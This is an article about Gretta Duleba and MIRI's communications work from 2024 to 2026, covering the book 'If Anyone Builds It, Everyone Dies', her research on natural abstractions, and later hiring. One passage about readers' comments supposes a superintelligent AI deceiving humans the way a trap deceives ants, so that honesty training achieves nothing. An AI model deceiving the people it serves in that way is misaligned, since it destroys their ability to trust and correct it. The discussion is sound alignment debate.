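### A small public output

One reader responded to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* by counting two technical governance papers and four media pieces featuring Yudkowsky, and asking whether that was all of MIRI's public output. A member of the communications team said there was more, but agreed that the output had been "quite small". Much of MIRI's energy had gone into hiring, starting new teams and moving to a larger office. The communications team had mostly been working on long projects that it would announce later, and some of MIRI's other work, such as talking to policymakers,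 produces nothing for the public to read.

A shortage of money does not explain it. MIRI spent about $5.6 million in 2024, less than it had expected, and projected ending the year with $16 million in reserve. It also dropped a planned fundraiser.

In April 2025, Howe wrote that some of the team were disappointed in how much they had published, but that they had always expected to spend 2024 "building capacity and finding our footing". This only partly matches what Duleba said in May 2024. She did want to build capacity, and hoped the new hires would soon be able to write for MIRI without getting important things wrong, so that it no longer depended on a few key people. There are signs that this was happening, since the technical governance team began asking the communications writers to help finish its papers in the second half of the year, and Howe says the results were good. But Duleba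 also wanted the team to produce high-quality material "at a much faster clip" within 2024, and it did not.

The published record also leaves out some of the team's work. Howe was holding back news of at least one large project begun in 2024, and said he could not yet properly credit Rogero's work. For 2025, he wrote, the team planned to err on the side of saying things in time, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording. His "hard mode" post was an early attempt at this. By writing in their own voices, staff could try more approaches and take the blame for errors individually.

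## Her role since the end of 2024, and what came of the plans

Toward the end of 2024, Duleba stopped managing the communications team to concentrate on working with Yudkowsky. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, moved to the team and took over some of her duties. Howe doesn't say who took over the rest.

MIRI's staff page *Gretta Duleba* listed her new title as executive assistant to Yudkowsky, with "special projects as needed". It also described her as having "formerly worked full time" for MIRI, which suggests that the new job was part-time. The page had the same wording in November 2025, when it was still accurate, and in June 2026, months after she had left. By September 2026, Duleba was calling herself an "independent technical alignment researcher" in her LessWrong profile.

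Duleba left partly because she wanted much more to do. She wrote that she was "wildly underutilized" after the launch of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She began working full-time on alignment research on 1 January 2026. When she described the change on LessWrong, she was still waiting to hear about a grant application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk.

### Research on natural abstractions

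Duleba works with the alignment researcher John Wentworth on natural abstractions. The idea is that different minds observing the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. If a person and an AI have the same concept of a tree, for example, researchers have some hope of finding out what the AI is thinking about and of talking to it without misunderstanding.

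She wrote that she had so far done much more studying than original thinking. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gave her about a week of material. He had never properly written down much of his thinking, so she began doing that too. This work resembles her old job at MIRI, where she also explained other people's arguments, though she now writes for researchers.

In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), Duleba complained that Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell kept returning to a few convenient examples, such as dogs, trees and a container of gas. They very rarely discussed "friendship" or "goodness", although much of the argument about alignment concerns such human values. So she drew up a list of concepts to test the mathematics on, much as programmers run new code through a fixed set of tests. The list includes balls in general and one particular ball called Bluey, oranges,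 dogs, monogamy and consciousness. She left verbs, adjectives and the relationships between concepts for later.

Her next post, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), set out the theory behind the list. Wentworth treats a mind as if it were doing statistics. The mind takes in data through its senses and builds a model that compresses the data but still makes good predictions. Anything in the model that the mind did not observe directly is a latent variable, or "latent". Statisticians often give intelligence as an example, because it can be measured only through proxies. Duleba argued that a ball is also a latent. A toddler receives only a stream of sights and touches, and from these infers that there is an object that will fly through the air in one piece and probably bounce.

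Wentworth and Lorell are looking for what they call natural latents. A natural latent must account for everything that the parts of a system reveal about one another, and an observer must be able to work it out from separate parts of the system. Their usual example is the temperature of a gas. Once someone knows the temperature, they can learn nothing more about the particles in one corner of the container by studying those in the opposite corner, and they could have measured the temperature in either place. With a vaguer summary, they could still learn something about one corner by studying the other. A summary that included the position of a single particle would be too specific, because nobody could work out that position from the opposite corner.

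Few latents pass this test, but Wentworth and Lorell expect those that do to work for any mind observing a similar environment. The need for a similar environment is a serious limitation for AI. Duleba pointed out that language models had mostly observed text written by people, and very little of the physical world. In reply to a reader, she also accepted that agents with different senses, experiences and goals would form different concepts. She hoped that some concepts were so useful that nearly every agent would pick them up, and said people would eventually find a way to test this.

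One reader nominated honesty for her list as a possible hard case. Someone who sets a poisoned ant trap deceives the ants, but few people would call that dishonest, because nobody thinks of ants as partners in a conversation. If a superintelligent AI saw humans the same way, training it to be honest might achieve nothing. Another reader replied that an ambush deceives the enemy, yet most people think a false surrender is worse, because both sides benefit from being able to trust a white flag. That reply works for enemies who need something from each other, but the first reader was worried about an AI that needs nothing from people. Temperature is little help as an example here, so Duleba's complaint about the choice of examples was a good one. Her list doesn't yet fix the problem, because she hasn't shown that any of the difficult concepts on it is a natural latent.

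Readers also questioned the statistical approach. Duleba had looked for other ways to model minds and was surprised to find no serious alternative to probability. One reader recommended the work of Joseph Halpern, who studies other ways of representing uncertainty, and she agreed she would probably have to read him before writing properly about the alternatives. She described such write-ups as mostly a "prelude to the real work".

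### The book and its supplements

All three durable products that MIRI was considering in May 2024 appeared. The new website came first, in early 2025. The short book for general readers became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which came out on 16 September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. Online supplements to the book replaced the detailed reference that Duleba had wanted.

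MIRI was further along with the book in 2024 than her strategy suggested. Soares announced it in May 2025, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, and said the two had been working on it for over a year. Someone who had helped with it said they had read an early draft a year before. So Duleba wrote that MIRI was "exploring" a book at about the time a draft already existed. The book was probably also the large project that Howe would not discuss in April 2025.

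Soares described the book's purpose much as she had. He wrote that many people were alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and he wanted to bring the conversation into the mainstream. The book is about 60,000 words long. Bensinger, who had spent years trying to make the same arguments, told the two authors they had "solved the problem" of how to make them.

A reader whose friend was terrified of AI asked why, if the danger was so close, MIRI was holding the book back for four months. A MIRI employee replied that this was about as fast as commercial publishing goes, and that a more typical schedule would have added three to twenty months. MIRI could have published the book itself, but expected to reach far fewer people that way. Other readers disliked the cover, and one had at first thought the book was self-published. One suggested testing designs on people who buy books in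 airports, saying their taste mattered more than LessWrong's.

Soares also asked sympathetic readers to order early, because publishers had told MIRI that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of becoming a bestseller. Its place on the list may therefore partly reflect how well MIRI mobilized people who already agreed with it. Duleba had wanted above all to reach policymakers, and sales don't measure whether the book changed any of their minds.

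Duleba wrote that she supported Yudkowsky through "writing, editing, and launching" the book, but did not say which chapters she worked on or what she did for the launch. She also did not mention the supplements, which MIRI credits to Yudkowsky and Soares, with help from the communications team, which she no longer managed.

A reader of an advance copy thought the book told a unified story because it did not stop to address too many objections, and hoped the online discussions would cover the others. MIRI expected the supplements to stay useful long after the launch.

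By June 2026 the book was on sale in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year. The Mandarin edition may matter most to MIRI's plan, since a worldwide halt would need China's agreement.

### The communications team after Duleba

In 2025 the team focused on a single goal, a successful launch. A post on Sabien's *Author* page on MIRI's blog invited readers with graphic design skills to try designing the advertisements. MIRI later admitted that it had neglected other work in the rush.

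At the end of the year it set out to hire between two and eight people within about three months. Besides the editor, writer and social media manager, it wanted:

- a core communications manager to look after the website, blog, inboxes and existing social media accounts
- a media outreach director to build a network of journalists and online creators
- an analyst to find out which messages worked and which confused people
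- a "pipeline builder" to develop reliable ways of reaching new audiences

MIRI expected to pay most people between $80,000 and $160,000, and "stellar" candidates much more. It invited any national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch.

The advertisement promised a year of "ambitious experimentation" by largely self-directed staff, each pursuing different projects. This was a looser way of working than the one Howe had described in 2024, when any colleague could send a draft back. Duleba had found it hard to measure which channels worked, and the analyst's job addressed that unsolved problem. MIRI illustrated the new approach with an imaginary team meeting in which someone reports trying half a dozen metaphors for one common confusion and finding the one that makes most sense to people.

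MIRI did fill the core communications job, hiring Donald Gauvreau, who had evaluated AI output for a Google project and worked as a freelance editor and teacher, according to MIRI's *Donald Gauvreau* page. The title sounds like Duleba's old one, but MIRI had advertised a job maintaining its channels, with no mention of running the team. The team also has two generalists, Alex Beck and Tobias Martin. According to their MIRI pages, Beck spent seven years supporting AI safety organizations, including work as a chef, and Martin had a career in education policy and technology. MIRI gives no starting dates for the three, so they may not all have been hired in the same round.

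The people Duleba hired stayed at MIRI. By June 2026, Stewart was head of outreach, according to MIRI's *Harlan Stewart* page, and Howe was lead media analyst, according to its *Mitchell Howe* page. Howe's job was to monitor public understanding of AI and the effect of MIRI's messages. Rogero was still writing memos for MIRI that month. Neither title identifies an overall head of communications.

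The biggest change from 2024 was in wave content, which Duleba had put second and MIRI had been bad at. In MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing*, the team introduced AI StopWatch, a channel with news and commentary seven days a week, daily digests and a podcast. It may have grown out of the public version of his staff digest that Stewart was already trying out in early 2025. StopWatch also covers jobs, robots, privacy and the spread of low-quality AI content. MIRI hoped that people who came for these subjects would be more willing to hear its views on extinction. This approach is gentler than the bluntness Duleba had defended, although MIRI still demanded a halt. The newsletter gave no readership figures for the channel.

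MIRI also became less dependent on Yudkowsky in public, as Duleba had wanted. All the staff media appearances it highlighted that June were by Soares or Bourgon. Soares joined a panel debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence, and Bourgon spoke in a Fox News segment. But both men had led MIRI since before the strategy, so this did not solve the problem of finding a new spokesperson. MIRI also reported that a survey taken before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard showed an effect on views of existential risk. The newsletter did not give the size of the effect, and people who choose to attend a book talk are probably easier to persuade than most.

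Duleba had hoped to expand into video and possibly film, but other people made the most prominent examples. The YouTube channel Rational Animations based a video on the book's tenth chapter. The documentary *The AI Doc* sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. Two MIRI staff members gave interviews for it, but MIRI was not otherwise involved in making it. MIRI did promote the film and write a Q&A for viewers.

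MIRI was still asking for a worldwide halt in late 2026. By then, according to its updates page, AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. There is no available evidence that Duleba's strategy or MIRI's campaign led to those calls. A slowdown is also less than MIRI wants. MIRI reported that in June 2026 Anthropic came out in favor of being able to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, to give society and alignment research time to catch up, whereas the halt MIRI wants might last decades.
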